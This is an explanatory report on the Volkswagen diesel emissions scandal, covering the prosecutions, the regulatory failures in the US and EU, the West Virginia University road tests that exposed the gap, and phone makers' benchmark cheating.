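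How far above them the knowledge went is still in dispute. Martin Winterkorn, chief executive from 2007 to 2015, received a memo about the American findings in May 2014. Fortune (2016), citing the German newspaper Bild, quotes an internal memo from that month warning that there was "no well-founded explanation" of the emissions to offer the authorities. Volkswagen says it has no record of whether Winterkorn took notice of the memo he received, according to Insurance Journal (2016). A second memo, in November, gave the cost of the North American problem as about €20 million.

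The most direct evidence concerns a meeting on 27 July 2015. US prosecutors and Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen engineer who later pleaded guilty, agree that Schmidt and a colleague explained the cheating to Winterkorn there. According to Parloff, Schmidt's lawyer wrote that Winterkorn then sent Schmidt to seek an informal meeting with a senior Californian official, and that other executives approved what Schmidt would say. Schmidt was seeking a lighter sentence, which gave him a reason to emphasise his superiors' part. Winterkorn has denied knowing of any wrongdoing. Even if Schmidt's account is right, it shows that Winterkorn learned of the software only after the company had been selling the cars for years.

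Many people have blamed a culture of fear. Winterkorn was known as an imperious manager who carried a micrometer to measure car parts himself. Parloff suggests that the fraud may have started among engineers who were afraid to tell executives that the company's goals conflicted with the law. But staff did raise objections with their managers in 2006, 2007 and 2013, so fear may better explain why the managers did not pass the problem further up and why almost nobody went outside the company. In Braunschweig, engineers testified that they had warned of the consequences, but their superiors testified that nobody had ever discussed anything illegal, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Urteile im VW-Skandal*.

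Weak enforcement is a better-supported explanation, particularly in Europe. Parloff notes that German law has no criminal liability for companies and, according to the law professor Carsten Momsen, does not punish lying to regulators. National authorities were also reluctant to handicap their own carmakers while neighbouring countries seemed to tolerate the same tricks. By early 2018 Volkswagen had paid no government penalty in Europe, where it had sold about 8 million of the cars. German authorities later imposed fines in the billions. But Volkswagen developed the US'07 software for the United States, which had a stricter limit and more active regulators. Lax European enforcement cannot explain that decision, though it may have helped make cheating seem normal.

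Collusion among German carmakers over the size of urea tanks can explain only part of the scandal. It is relevant to the three-litre cars, which injected less urea on the road partly so that Audi could keep the tank small. If every maker fitted a small tank, none would lose customers to a rival that gave up boot space for a cleaner car. But the first two-litre cars sold in the United States used NOx traps and had no urea tank. An agreement on tank size also would not require anyone to write software that recognises a test.

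The evidence best supports a simpler account, in which a few managers chose to cheat when they could not meet the emissions limit on time and on budget, and their successors found it easier to continue than to confess. Low fines and deference to superiors made both choices easier.

### The trials of individuals

American courts acted first. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* announced the company's plea agreement and charges against six executives and employees. By early 2018 eight engineers had been charged, but only two were in the United States. Most were in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens beyond the European Union. James Liang, an engineer with no staff under him, received 40 months in prison. Schmidt, who had taken part in the cover-up, received seven years. The judge said he wanted to deter other company officials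 from following illegal orders.

A German court gave Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and ordered him to pay €1.1 million. His fraud conviction became final in December 2025, according to cash.ch's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*.

The regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud in May 2025, after 174 days of hearings with about 150 witnesses. It sentenced a former head of diesel engine development to four and a half years in prison and a manager responsible for powertrain electronics to two years and seven months. A former development chief and a department head received suspended sentences. All four verdicts are still under appeal.

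Another trial began in April 2026, and one of its five defendants comes from a supplier, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Landgericht Braunschweig* (2026). The last of the large trials opened on 24 November 2026 and concerns more than nine million vehicles, according to onvista's *VW-Dieselaffäre* (2026). It began with six defendants because the court had conditionally closed the case against a seventh that month. The indictment dates from 2021 and the last hearing is scheduled for December 2028, more than 13 years after the scandal broke, according to the news report *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*. On the opening day, two defence lawyers called for acquittals and criticised the delay. Four trials are now running in parallel in Braunschweig, and more than 30 people face separate proceedings over allegedly false testimony.

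Prosecutors claim that Winterkorn knew details of the software by May 2014 at the latest, according to Trend's *Manažéri Volkswagenu sú vinní, súd v kauze Dieselgate rozhodol*. He rejects the charges. The court has provisionally halted his case because of his health, and he may never stand trial.

Volkswagen also sought damages from its former executives. Under a settlement reached in 2021, Winterkorn was to pay €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million, while insurers covered most of the total of about €288 million. A German court has since struck down the shareholders' approval of Stadler's part because they had received too little information about his wealth. It has not yet ruled on Winterkorn's part, which would be less than the $18.6 million Volkswagen paid him in 2014.

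## Why did the official tests pass the cars for years?

The official tests passed the cars because regulators in America and Europe ran little besides published test cycles, which Volkswagen's software recognised. Repeating a published test can expose a carmaker that reports false results, but not a car that really does run clean whenever it is on the test rollers.

### Certification in the United States

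American carmakers do most of the certification testing themselves, according to *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. A carmaker puts models that share an engine design and emissions controls into a "test group", runs sample cars through five standard cycles and sends the results to the EPA. The cycles simulate city driving, rural roads, hard acceleration at high speed, a 35 °C day with the air conditioning on, and city driving at about −7 °C.

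EPA staff review the application and choose some cars, partly at random and partly by risk, to retest at the agency's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. If they are satisfied, the EPA issues a certificate that allows the maker to sell the whole group. California's regulator relies on the EPA for these retests.

The application must also list every auxiliary emission control device. This is any part of the design that detects a change in a condition, such as temperature, speed or gear, in order to alter how the emissions controls work. A maker may use a declared device if it meets one of four exceptions:

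- The standard test cycles largely cover the conditions in which it operates.
- The car needs it for protection against damage or an accident.
- It operates only while the engine is starting.
- It is for emergency vehicles, and the maker can justify it.

A device that weakens a car's emissions controls in normal driving is an illegal defeat device unless an exception applies, such as the one for protecting the engine. A function that reduced exhaust gas recirculation in extreme cold, to stop soot from clogging a valve, might qualify as protection, but software that reduced it whenever the car left the test cycle would not.

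Some defeat devices result from poor design, or from engineers misunderstanding how the engine and its emissions controls interact, rather than from fraud, so the EPA wants to see all the devices and judge them itself. This works for honest mistakes, but a maker that intends to cheat can simply not disclose the device, as Volkswagen did.

Since 2004, makers have also had to test privately owned cars at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles, and the EPA tests some as well. These tests can find a catalyst that wears out too soon. But before 2015 the EPA relied on the standard test cycles, so a Volkswagen's software could detect a test at 50,000 miles as easily as when the car was new.

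### Type approval in Europe

*Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, by Gieseke and Gerbrandy (2017), presents the findings of a European Parliament committee that heard 64 witnesses. It describes a system that left carmakers much more choice.

| | United States | European Union before 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a model | the EPA | any one of 28 national authorities |
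| Who tests it | the maker, with some repeat tests by the EPA | a test firm, often in the maker's own laboratory |
| Where the fees go | to the US Treasury | partly to the authorities and test firms |
| Emissions cycles | five, from −7 to 35 °C | mainly one, at 20 to 30 °C |
| Must the maker declare devices? | yes | no, except at specified low temperatures |

An approval from one country was valid throughout the EU, and only the authority that had granted it could effectively withdraw it. Carmakers could therefore look for an authority that worked quickly, charged little or interpreted the rules flexibly. They usually chose the test firm too, and authorities seldom objected. Some test firms also sold carmakers advice on emissions tests. A firm that ran extra tests on its own initiative would have raised its costs and might have lost a customer.

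The authorities and test firms denied that these payments compromised them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said it had no concrete evidence of a conflict of interest. The payments cannot explain why the tests missed Volkswagen's software, because the EPA, which had its own laboratory and a budget set by Congress, missed it too. An honest tester who ran the European cycle exactly as prescribed would also have passed the cars.

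The duty to declare devices made more difference. Until April 2016, EU law did not generally require car makers to disclose software that changed the emissions controls under particular conditions, and no national authority asked them to. The United States did require disclosure, which did not prevent the cheating but helped to end it. According to Gieseke and Gerbrandy, Volkswagen's admission resulted from the EPA's demand that it justify the emissions strategies in its diesel cars.

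### The EPA's explanation

The EPA gave its auditors three reasons for not finding the software sooner. Diesels were such a small fraction of American cars that the agency did not think they merited extra oversight. Volkswagen had not declared the software. When the EPA repeated manufacturers' tests, it used only the standard test cycles, so it could not detect a device designed to operate on exactly those cycles.

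The auditors did not test these reasons, which came from the EPA itself. They examined the agency's controls as of 2017 and early 2018, not those in place while Volkswagen was cheating. The audit is therefore good evidence of how the EPA explained its failure, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the agency had proposed less predictable tests before 2015, or why the agency had no such tests.

Of the three reasons, the reliance on standard cycles explains the most. The EPA may have tested few diesels because there were few of them, but testing more on the same cycles would have found nothing. Volkswagen's false declaration explains why the paperwork looked clean, but the EPA repeats some tests because it does not rely entirely on what makers declare.

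The EPA had improved its tests by going from a single cycle in 1972 to five, which made them more like ordinary driving and helped against simpler tricks. General Motors' Cadillacs, for example, had polluted more when the air conditioning was on, and one of the five cycles now requires it to be on. But the regulations specify in detail how a driver must follow each cycle, so a carmaker could prepare for a new cycle by storing another pair of curves. Fox Business' *Audit* notes that critics had called the EPA's methods predictable and outdated.

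### The truck engines of 1998

The EPA had already caught most of the heavy diesel engine industry using similar methods. On 22 October 1998, it and the Department of Justice announced a settlement with seven manufacturers, which EPA's *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement* lists as Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Renault and Volvo. Together they had about 95 per cent of the American market and had sold 1.3 million engines with defeat devices.

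The official test for these engines simulated stop-and-go city driving, but lorries also cover long distances on motorways. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Judge approves emissions settlement* reports that the engines switched to a fuel-saving mode on motorways. Hotter, more efficient combustion uses less diesel but forms more NOx. The EPA said NOx emissions rose to as much as three times the permitted level.

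The engine computers sensed timing, speed and temperature to decide when to switch, according to Margo Oge, who ran the EPA's Office of Mobile Sources. Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers' 1998 Battle With EPA* quotes her explaining at the time that emissions stayed low as long as conditions resembled the federal test, and that NOx otherwise doubled or tripled.

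The companies settled but denied breaking the law. They also claimed that the EPA had known about their engine designs, according to Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*. If so, the agency had tolerated the practice for some time before punishing it. Because of the settlement, no court had to rule on these claims. Government lawyers argued that the companies' public claims of innocence were irrelevant because they had signed the agreements voluntarily, according to Transport Topics' *U.S. Urges Judge to Back EPA Engine Settlement*. A federal judge approved the agreements in 1999.

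The civil penalty was $83.4 million, or about $64 for each of the 1.3 million engines. The Department of Justice called it the largest in the history of environmental enforcement. The companies also had to meet stricter limits and make rebuilt engines run cleaner, and the total cost exceeded $1 billion, or at least $770 an engine. The government expected the settlement to prevent 75 million tons of NOx emissions over 27 years, more than the whole country emitted in three years, according to edie's *Diesel engine industry face 1bn settlement*.

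Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel later asked to postpone the stricter limits, but a court refused in September 2002, less than a month before the deadline. The settlement did not stop every company that signed it from using defeat devices. Cummins agreed to another settlement, worth $1.675 billion, over pickup engines that the EPA caught with tests introduced after the Volkswagen scandal, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in 'Defeat Device' Settlement* (2024).

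### Why road tests followed for trucks and not for cars

After the truck cases, regulators began working on ways to measure heavy vehicles' emissions on the road. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science body, led a pilot programme between 2000 and 2005 to develop a road test for trucks already in service. It used portable emissions measurement systems (PEMS), instruments that a vehicle carries while it drives. *PEMS Light Duty Vehicles Application*, a paper about measurements in Milan, describes research programmes in Europe, the United States and Japan that were bringing the instruments into regulation for heavy vehicles. The law did not require their use on cars.

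Part of the reason was that manufacturers designed PEMS only for heavy vehicles before 2007. Early equipment was hard to fit in a car, where it added weight and gave less accurate results. This explains a delay of a few years, but by November 2010 the JRC had concluded that the instruments measured NOx from cars accurately enough to be useful for regulation.

Europe's rules were also more lenient for cars than for trucks. After the American truck cases, Europe required truck makers to disclose their emissions strategies but did not extend the rule to cars. Commission representatives told the parliamentary inquiry that they had thought defeat devices would be too expensive to develop for cars. The General Motors case of 1995, which involved about 470,000 cars, should have cast doubt on this. The assumption was also wrong about Volkswagen, whose software ran on a control unit that the car needed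 anyway.

In 1998, after citing Ford and Honda over devices in their vehicles, the EPA also wrote to carmakers requiring them to disclose and justify every auxiliary device. It did not add routine road tests for cars, and the audit does not explain why. One reason was probably that diesel cars were only a small part of American traffic, whereas the seven truck engine makers supplied nearly the whole market for heavy diesels. Without routine road tests, the agency relied on carmakers to declare their devices honestly, although it had already penalised several of them for failing to do so.

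### What European officials knew

European officials had much more reason to worry about diesel cars, because diesels were more than half of new sales in most member states. By 2004 or 2005, when the Commission was drafting the Euro 5 and Euro 6 standards, there were already signs that diesel cars met the NOx limits in the laboratory but greatly exceeded them on the road. The JRC started testing cars on the road in 2007, and *Mobile Measurement of Pollutant Emissions and Fuel Consumption of Road Vehicles* (Rubino, Bonnel and colleagues, 2007) described the early work that December.

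The JRC presented the larger results at a workshop in November 2010 and published them early in 2011 in Weiss, Bonnel and colleagues' *Analyzing on-road emissions of light-duty vehicles with portable emission measurement systems (PEMS)*. It found that diesel cars emitted on average two to four times the NOx limit on the road, and up to 14 times the limit over individual stretches of a trip. Member states, carmakers and campaigners all had access to the findings, but the researchers had removed the names of the cars. The JRC had not set out to find cheats. Its later note, *JRC 2011 and 2013 studies on methodologies to measure light-duty vehicle emissions*, explains that the studies compared ways of measuring emissions.

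Some researchers nevertheless noticed signs of cheating. In April 2012 a JRC e-mail described a Euro 5 diesel that met its limits only between 20 and 30 °C, the temperature range of the official test. The temperature at which the engine started also affected its settings for at least 20 minutes, roughly the length of the test. An official in the Commission's industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". The Commission did not act on the e-mail, and the department's director-general and one of its directors later said that nobody had told them about it. The e-mail concerned only one car, and a temperature range is weaker evidence of intent than a stored copy of a test cycle, but it was a good reason to examine more cars.

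A 2013 JRC report mentioned that cars might use "defeat strategies" in normal driving. That January, the Danish environment minister, Ida Auken, had written to two commissioners that Denmark and many other countries might miss their air quality targets because of car emissions. She called the timetable for introducing road tests "unacceptable". The commissioners replied that the new test would apply from 2017 or 2018 at the latest.

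### Why nobody acted

Most officials thought they already knew why cars emitted more on the road than in the test. The European test cycle, last revised in the 1990s, involved low speeds and gentle acceleration, so a car could pass it honestly and still pollute heavily on a motorway. Carmakers also tuned their engines for the cycle, which officials generally regarded as exploiting a poor test rather than breaking the law. Because both explanations were partly true, officials saw no reason to look for a defeat device as well.

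A better test took years to introduce. The Commission had intended road tests to apply from 2014, but they only became part of type approval in 2017. Developing a repeatable test on open roads was difficult, but Gieseke and Gerbrandy also blame industry pressure and governments that did not want to burden carmakers after the 2008 financial crisis. Carmakers and other automotive firms supplied more than half the members of the working group that developed the test. Six countries, including France, Italy and Spain, held up a vote on the first set of rules in March 2015, which delayed the rules' adoption by almost two months.

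Responsibility for enforcement was also divided. One Commission department handled emission standards and another handled air quality. The Commission maintained that only the member states had a duty to look for defeat devices. Several national authorities and test firms replied that they had no test method for finding one, although EU law allowed them to run extra tests. Before September 2015, they ran only the official test when approving a car.

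The inquiry committee rejected these excuses. It concluded that member states had broken their legal duty to enforce the ban on defeat devices and that the Commission was guilty of maladministration, the EU's term for poor or failed administration. The Commission had argued that it lacked evidence of cheating, and the committee answered that "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought". The committee was a political body that could not summon witnesses, and it judged these officials after the scandal had broken. But its main findings on this point rest on the Commission's own e-mails and letters.

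### Were there clear warning signs?

Experts from other regulators, non-governmental organisations and industry, whom the audit does not name, told the EPA's auditors that there had been no clear red flag. They said the software was sophisticated, and that people had assumed the damage to a company's reputation and the heavy American penalties would deter fraud. Those who worked for regulators may have had an interest in describing the fraud as hard to foresee, since their own agencies could have missed it too.

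There is a reasonable case that Volkswagen's own cheating was hard to spot. Its cars had passed the official tests, and most other diesels in Europe also emitted far more on the road than in the tests, so the company did not stand out. According to Gieseke and Gerbrandy, even researchers and campaigners who had publicised this difference generally did not suspect defeat devices. Reading the engine software to look for them was also impractical. Contag's team could later search files quickly only because they knew what kind of code to look for.

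However, the EPA had reason to doubt its own test even without suspecting Volkswagen. The truck cases had shown that engine computers could tell a test from normal driving, and that most of an industry might use them that way. Volkswagen's method was more precise because it compared a trip with a stored test cycle instead of reacting to general driving conditions. But a drive that departed from the official cycle could have exposed either method. The EPA didn't announce such tests for cars until September 2015, more than a year after a university team had reported Volkswagen's high emissions on the road.

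The assumption about deterrence was also weak. Truck engine makers had been subject to the same American law, and their penalty came to $64 an engine. In 1974 the EPA had cited Volkswagen itself for failing to disclose two devices that altered the emissions controls on about 25,000 cars. A case that old is weak evidence about the managers of 2006, but it shows that carmakers sometimes left devices off their declarations.

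Colorado used roadside instruments to measure the exhaust of passing vehicles, a method called remote sensing. The data contained anomalies in Volkswagen cars before the university study, but analysts found them only in retrospect. The EPA told its auditors that such data were voluminous, of unknown quality and expensive to prepare for use, so it consulted them only occasionally.

Laboratories could have found a clearer sign without road tests. Exhaust catalysts need heat to work, so a test cycle repeated with a warm engine should not normally produce much more NOx than the cold start that the European test prescribes, but in many European diesels it did. The EPA told the parliamentary inquiry that this behaviour was one reason it had questioned Volkswagen further. When the Dutch authority varied its tests after September 2015, it found that 16 of the 30 vehicles it investigated emitted more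 at a particular speed, time, distance or temperature. It asked the makers to explain, because some of the emission control strategies behind these results might have been legal.

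## How did a university team expose the gap?

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by measuring diesel cars on ordinary roads. In the spring of 2013 they drove three cars, two of them Volkswagens, around California with instruments attached to the exhaust pipes. The Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the American limit for NOx. Both had passed the official city test on the rollers at the Californian regulator's laboratory that same spring.

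### Looking for a clean diesel

The project began as an attempt to show European lawmakers that carmakers could make cleaner diesels. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted far more NOx on the road than in the official test. European makers were already selling diesels in the United States under a much stricter limit. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) gives the history of the project. The ICCT asked for bids in November 2012. Horiba, which makes portable emissions instruments, told the university about the request, and the team sent in a proposal the same month. The team priced the work at about $194,000 with several options, and the ICCT awarded $69,387.

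The ICCT wanted two cars with urea injection and one with a NOx trap. The team had planned to test them around Morgantown, the university's home town, and in northern Florida, but moved the project to southern California to find suitable cars. The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board, had a certification laboratory there, at El Monte, and the team added it to the plan to get a baseline for its road results.

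The final report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), calls the cars only A, B and C. Carder and colleagues later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta with a NOx trap, a Volkswagen Passat with urea injection and a BMW X5 with urea injection. The team rented the Jetta and the BMW from two agencies and got the Passat from a private owner. The Jetta had covered 4,710 miles and the other two about 15,000 each. Before the tests, the engineers checked every car's engine computer for fault codes and found none.

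The team had learned this kind of work on trucks. According to WVU Today, the university's news service, the university's emissions centre built the world's first mobile on-board system for testing diesel emissions under a late-1990s contract to measure heavy engines in use.

### Measuring exhaust on the road

A portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) works out how many grams of a pollutant leave the exhaust pipe for each kilometre driven:

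1. A flow meter fixed to the end of the pipe measures how much gas is coming out.
2. A probe draws off a small sample and sends it through a tube heated to 191 °C, which stops water from condensing on the way.
3. Analysers inside the car measure the concentration of NOx in the sample.
4. Multiplying the concentration by the flow gives the grams of NOx emitted each second.
5. Adding up the seconds and dividing by the distance, which comes from a satellite receiver, gives grams per kilometre.

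For example, a car that emits 0.01 grams a second releases 36 grams in an hour. If it covers 50 km in that hour, it emits 720 mg per kilometre.

The equipment could distort the result, so the team powered it with a small petrol generator instead of the car's engine. The load in each Volkswagen, including two people, was a little over 300 kg, about the weight of four adults. This made the cars roughly a tenth heavier than the weight American rules set for them on the rollers. Extra weight makes an engine work harder and may raise NOx somewhat, but carrying four adults is normal use for a family car.

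To check the portable system, the team put the Passat on the rollers at El Monte and measured its exhaust with that system and the laboratory's equipment at the same time. The laboratory recorded 18 mg of NOx per kilometre on the American city test, the FTP-75, and the portable system recorded 15. On the European test, the figures were 37 and 35. The portable system tended to read low because it missed part of some large spikes, so its error could not explain the hundreds of extra milligrams it measured on the road. The portable system also measured carbon monoxide far below the legal limit in all three cars, so the excess was specific to NOx.

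### The results on the road

The team defined five routes. One followed motorways between central Los Angeles and Ontario, a city to its east. Another climbed about 1,000 metres from Ontario towards Mount Baldy and came back down. The other three ran through central Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The Los Angeles city route was almost the same as the one officials had used decades earlier to develop the FTP-75 test, so it matched the conditions of the official test as closely as a real street can.

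The table shows average NOx in milligrams per kilometre, with the multiple of the 43 mg limit in brackets. The team drove most routes twice in each car.

| Route | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 614 (14) | 344 (8) | 48 (1.1) |
| City, Los Angeles | 989 (23) | 809 (19) | 70 (1.6) |
| Mountain road | 1,505 (35) | 671 (16) | 409 (9.5) |
| City, San Diego | 1,480 (34) | 675 (16) | not driven |
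| City, San Francisco | not driven | 815 (19) | 53 (1.2) |
| Official city test on the rollers | 22 (0.5) | 16 (0.4) | not run |

The 43 mg limit applies to a car over its full useful life of 120,000 miles. The stricter 31 mg limit, which Volkswagen's engineers had struggled to meet, applies at 50,000 miles. All three cars had been driven less than 16,000 miles, so comparing them with the 43 mg limit was lenient. Against the stricter limit, every multiple in the table would be about 40 per cent higher.

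The BMW did well, but its average emissions were slightly above the limit even on the three routes other than the mountain road, although some single runs fell below it. Thompson and colleagues overstate this result in the report's summary, where they describe the car as at or below the standard on those routes. The BMW also had easier conditions in Los Angeles, where the team drove it on a public holiday and it averaged 38 km/h, while the Volkswagens averaged 24 km/h in weekday traffic. The San Francisco route gives a better comparison. The Passat emitted about 15 times as much NOx as the BMW there, although both cars used urea injection and the BMW was about a tonne heavier.

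The Passat also made a 3,968 km trip from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The gas analysers worked for only about 59 per cent of the distance, because cold nights caused condensation inside them and rain stopped them on part of the return journey. Over the distance they measured, the car averaged 260 mg per kilometre, or six times the limit. It met the limit on flat stretches of the San Joaquin Valley, with the cruise control set to about 120 km/h, but emitted far more when it crossed mountains.

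### Why the laboratory result was decisive

High emissions on the road would have been weak evidence by themselves, because the cars might have had faulty catalysts or previous drivers might have mistreated them. But the two Volkswagens had also gone through the official test in the regulator's own laboratory and had emitted half the limit or less, so their catalysts could evidently remove the NOx. Thompson and colleagues took the laboratory result as confirmation that the cars were working as intended, not knowing that Volkswagen intended them to control emissions fully only during tests.

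The Jetta emitted 28 to 68 times as much NOx on the road as in the lab, depending on the route, and the Passat 22 to 51 times as much. These figures are probably too low, because the official test starts with a cold engine, and the Passat emitted most of its NOx in the first minutes, before the catalyst had warmed up. The team always started its road tests with a warm engine, which should have lowered the cars' emissions.

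The El Monte results count against the most natural innocent explanation, that real driving is harder than the test. The laboratory also ran both Volkswagens over the US06, an official cycle with high speeds and hard acceleration. Its average speed is 78 km/h, the same as on the Los Angeles motorway route outside the rush hour, but a standard measure of acceleration is about twice as high. On the rollers, the Passat emitted NOx about 97 per cent below the city-test limit, or little more than 1 mg per kilometre. On the motorway, it emitted 344 mg. The Jetta emitted about 68 mg on the rollers and 614 mg on the motorway. Hills and traffic can raise emissions, but they are unlikely to raise the Passat's by a factor of more than 200 on a motorway route with little climbing.

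### What the measurements could not prove

The study showed a gap, but not what caused it or whether anyone intended it. Thompson and colleagues suggested several technical reasons why the Passat was so much dirtier than the BMW. The two cars might control their exhaust systems differently or use different types of catalyst, the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or the Passat might inject urea sparingly so that owners would not have to refill the tank so often. Volkswagen later admitted something close to this last suggestion about its three-litre cars, but the team described it as a design choice and did not suggest that the car behaved differently in a test.

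The Jetta's soot filter partly explained its results. On three routes, the filter burned itself clean during one of the car's two runs, and NOx on those runs was between 19 and 97 per cent higher. The team reasoned that the engine could not empty the NOx trap during this phase, so the trap filled up and NOx began to escape. The effect was small compared with a 35-fold excess. Even without it, the Jetta emitted 410 mg per kilometre on the motorway, more than nine times the limit.

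The Passat's clean running on flat motorways also pointed away from cheating, because it suggested an exhaust system that could not cope with hills and stop-start traffic. The team could not generalise from three cars, and its report warns readers not to. Thiruvengadam, who helped carry out the work, writes in *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* that the team "did not find any defeat devices" and that data on three vehicles cannot identify one.

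### Sixteen months to the admission

The team presented its data at a workshop on 30 March 2014 and delivered the final report on 15 May. The report did not name the cars, but Volkswagen's staff recognised the danger. Thiruvengadam quotes an internal email from Oliver Schmidt, then responsible for the company's environmental compliance in the United States. Schmidt wrote that the company should first decide whether to be honest, and added, "If we are not honest, everything stays as it is."

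Volkswagen chose not to be honest. The technical issues it blamed that October were hard to dismiss because the university team had also suggested technical causes. Without having to prove its explanations, the company only had to keep the regulators busy checking them.

Until Volkswagen announced a recall in December 2014, it could always attribute the gap to some road condition that the laboratory had not reproduced. With the recall, it claimed that new software would fix the problem, which the regulator could check. If Volkswagen's explanation had been right, the recalled cars should have been clean on the road. California's tests found them still too dirty, so the regulator could tell that the explanation was wrong without understanding the software. Volkswagen had meanwhile used the update to install the steering-wheel check.

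Even so, the road results alone did not put Volkswagen in breach, because American law had no road test for cars. The regulators' power came from certification. In the summer of 2015 they threatened not to approve the 2016 models, which would have cost Volkswagen a year's sales of diesel cars in the United States, a much more immediate threat than a fine. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the EPA issued its public notice on 18 September, sixteen months after the university's report.

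Thiruvengadam gives the regulator much of the credit. In his summary, the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated, and California "carried the torch". The university had neither the legal power nor the money for the long, detailed investigation needed to find the real reason for the high emissions.

### The wider study of 15 cars

In October 2014, while Volkswagen was offering its explanations, the ICCT published the larger study by Franco and colleagues. It covered 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, totaling more than 140 hours and 6,400 km. The three cars from West Virginia's project made 36 of those trips. The ICCT bought data on six more cars from Emissions Analytics, a British consultancy, which had driven each once over the same route. The other six came from anonymous contributors to the European working group on road tests.

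The study covered more cars but had less control over how they were chosen. Franco and colleagues say that an ideal study would choose its cars independently of manufacturers, for instance by renting them, and that only the American tests had met this standard. One of the European cars was a pre-production vehicle supplied by its maker. Some contributors asked the ICCT not to identify their cars, so it departed from its usual practice and removed every maker's name to treat them all alike.

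These results made the case for road tests much stronger by showing that high NOx emissions on the road were common among new diesels. But they also made Volkswagen stand out less. The worst car was a luxury saloon of a different make, although it was measured on only one trip. The Passat's 809 mg per kilometre in Los Angeles was 19 times the American limit, but only about 4.5 times the limit under Euro 5, the European standard in force when the team drove the car, and about 10 times the Euro 6 limit. The whole group averaged about 7 times the Euro 6 limit, so the Passat might not have stood out in Europe.

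Franco and colleagues argued that narrow test conditions encouraged engineers to control emissions during the test and not necessarily in normal use, and they called for better rules. They did not accuse any maker of using software to detect the test. That was fair, because road data from 15 anonymous cars could not show whether a maker had done so or had only tuned its engines for the test.

### Method, independence and luck

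The method was essential but not new. The European Commission's own scientists had found high NOx on the road years earlier, but they lacked a strict limit, a rule requiring carmakers to declare their software, and a regulator willing to act on the results. The West Virginia team had all three. The university later tested Fiat Chrysler diesels in a similar way.

Using ordinary cars protected the study from golden samples. This may have made little difference to the result, because Volkswagen had put the software in all the two-litre diesels it sold in the United States. The main benefit was probably that the team did not need Volkswagen's cooperation, since a company that lends a car knows who is testing it and can ask how.

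The ICCT had hoped to find that the cars were clean, which made its report of high emissions more credible. The university did have ties to the industry, however. Thiruvengadam lists manufacturers among its sponsors and counts more than 250 of its former students and staff at engine makers, vehicle makers and regulators. He argues that people listened partly because of the team's reputation. The industry ties could have made the researchers reluctant to embarrass a carmaker, but there is no sign that they did. The report was cautious and did not name the carmakers, but it published the numbers in full.

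Luck also played a major part, according to Thiruvengadam. With money for only three cars, the team could easily have picked a sample with one Volkswagen or none. The ICCT's request for a NOx trap made a Volkswagen more likely, because the company's older two-litre diesels used one. The move to California was luckier still. If the team had found its cars in West Virginia or Florida, it might still have measured high emissions on the road, but California's regulator, which could block Volkswagen's next models, would not have tested the same two cars on its own rollers.

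## How and why did phone makers single out benchmark apps?

Every Android app carries an identifier, and phone makers put the identifiers of popular benchmarks on a list in the phone's system software. When the owner opened a listed app, the phone ran its chip faster than it would have for other apps. Some later phones instead slowed popular apps and left benchmarks alone. Volkswagen's software had to infer a test from distance and time, whereas a phone only needs to check the app's identifier.

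Phone makers wanted higher benchmark scores because reviewers and buyers compared them. Phones from different brands often contained the same chip, so a difference of a few per cent could decide which phone ranked first.

### Speed, heat and battery life

A phone's main chip contains a processor for general work (the CPU) and another for graphics (the GPU). Each runs at a clock speed, measured in megahertz (MHz) or gigahertz (GHz). A processor does more work per second at a higher clock speed, but it usually needs a higher voltage, and power use rises with the clock speed multiplied by the square of the voltage. If a GPU's clock speed rises 11 per cent, from 480 to 532 MHz, and this requires 5 per cent more voltage, the GPU uses 1.11 × 1.05², or about 1.22 times, as much power. The extra power drains the battery faster and produces more heat.

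Phones have no fan, so heat builds up during a long game. Above a certain temperature, the software slows the chip sharply to protect the phone, and a game that ran smoothly at first may start to stutter.

To manage this, every phone's system software keeps adjusting the chip, raising the clock speed when an app has a lot to do and lowering it when the work stops. Many chips also combine a few large, fast CPU cores with smaller ones that use less power, and the software decides which cores handle which task. If the software has a list of app names, it instead applies the settings stored for each listed app, whatever the app is doing and however hot the phone is.

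### Extra speed for listed apps

In July 2013 a member of the hardware forum Beyond3D alleged that Samsung's Galaxy S4 let its GPU reach top speed only in certain benchmarks. Klug and Shimpi (2013), in *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, checked the claim for the review site AnandTech. They used the international version of the phone, which had Samsung's own chip. Anyone could see the current GPU speed on this version by typing a command, which let Klug and Shimpi watch the speed while apps ran.

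| App | Highest GPU speed (MHz) |
|---|---|
| AnTuTu, Quadrant and GLBenchmark 2.5.1 (benchmarks) | 532 |
| GFXBench 2.7 (the successor to GLBenchmark) | 480 |
| Games | 480 |

GLBenchmark and its newer version, GFXBench, gave the clearest comparison, because their publisher confirmed that their basic tests were identical. The phone drew 43.2 million triangles a second in GLBenchmark and 37.9 million in GFXBench. It did the same work 14 per cent faster in GLBenchmark because it treated the two versions differently.

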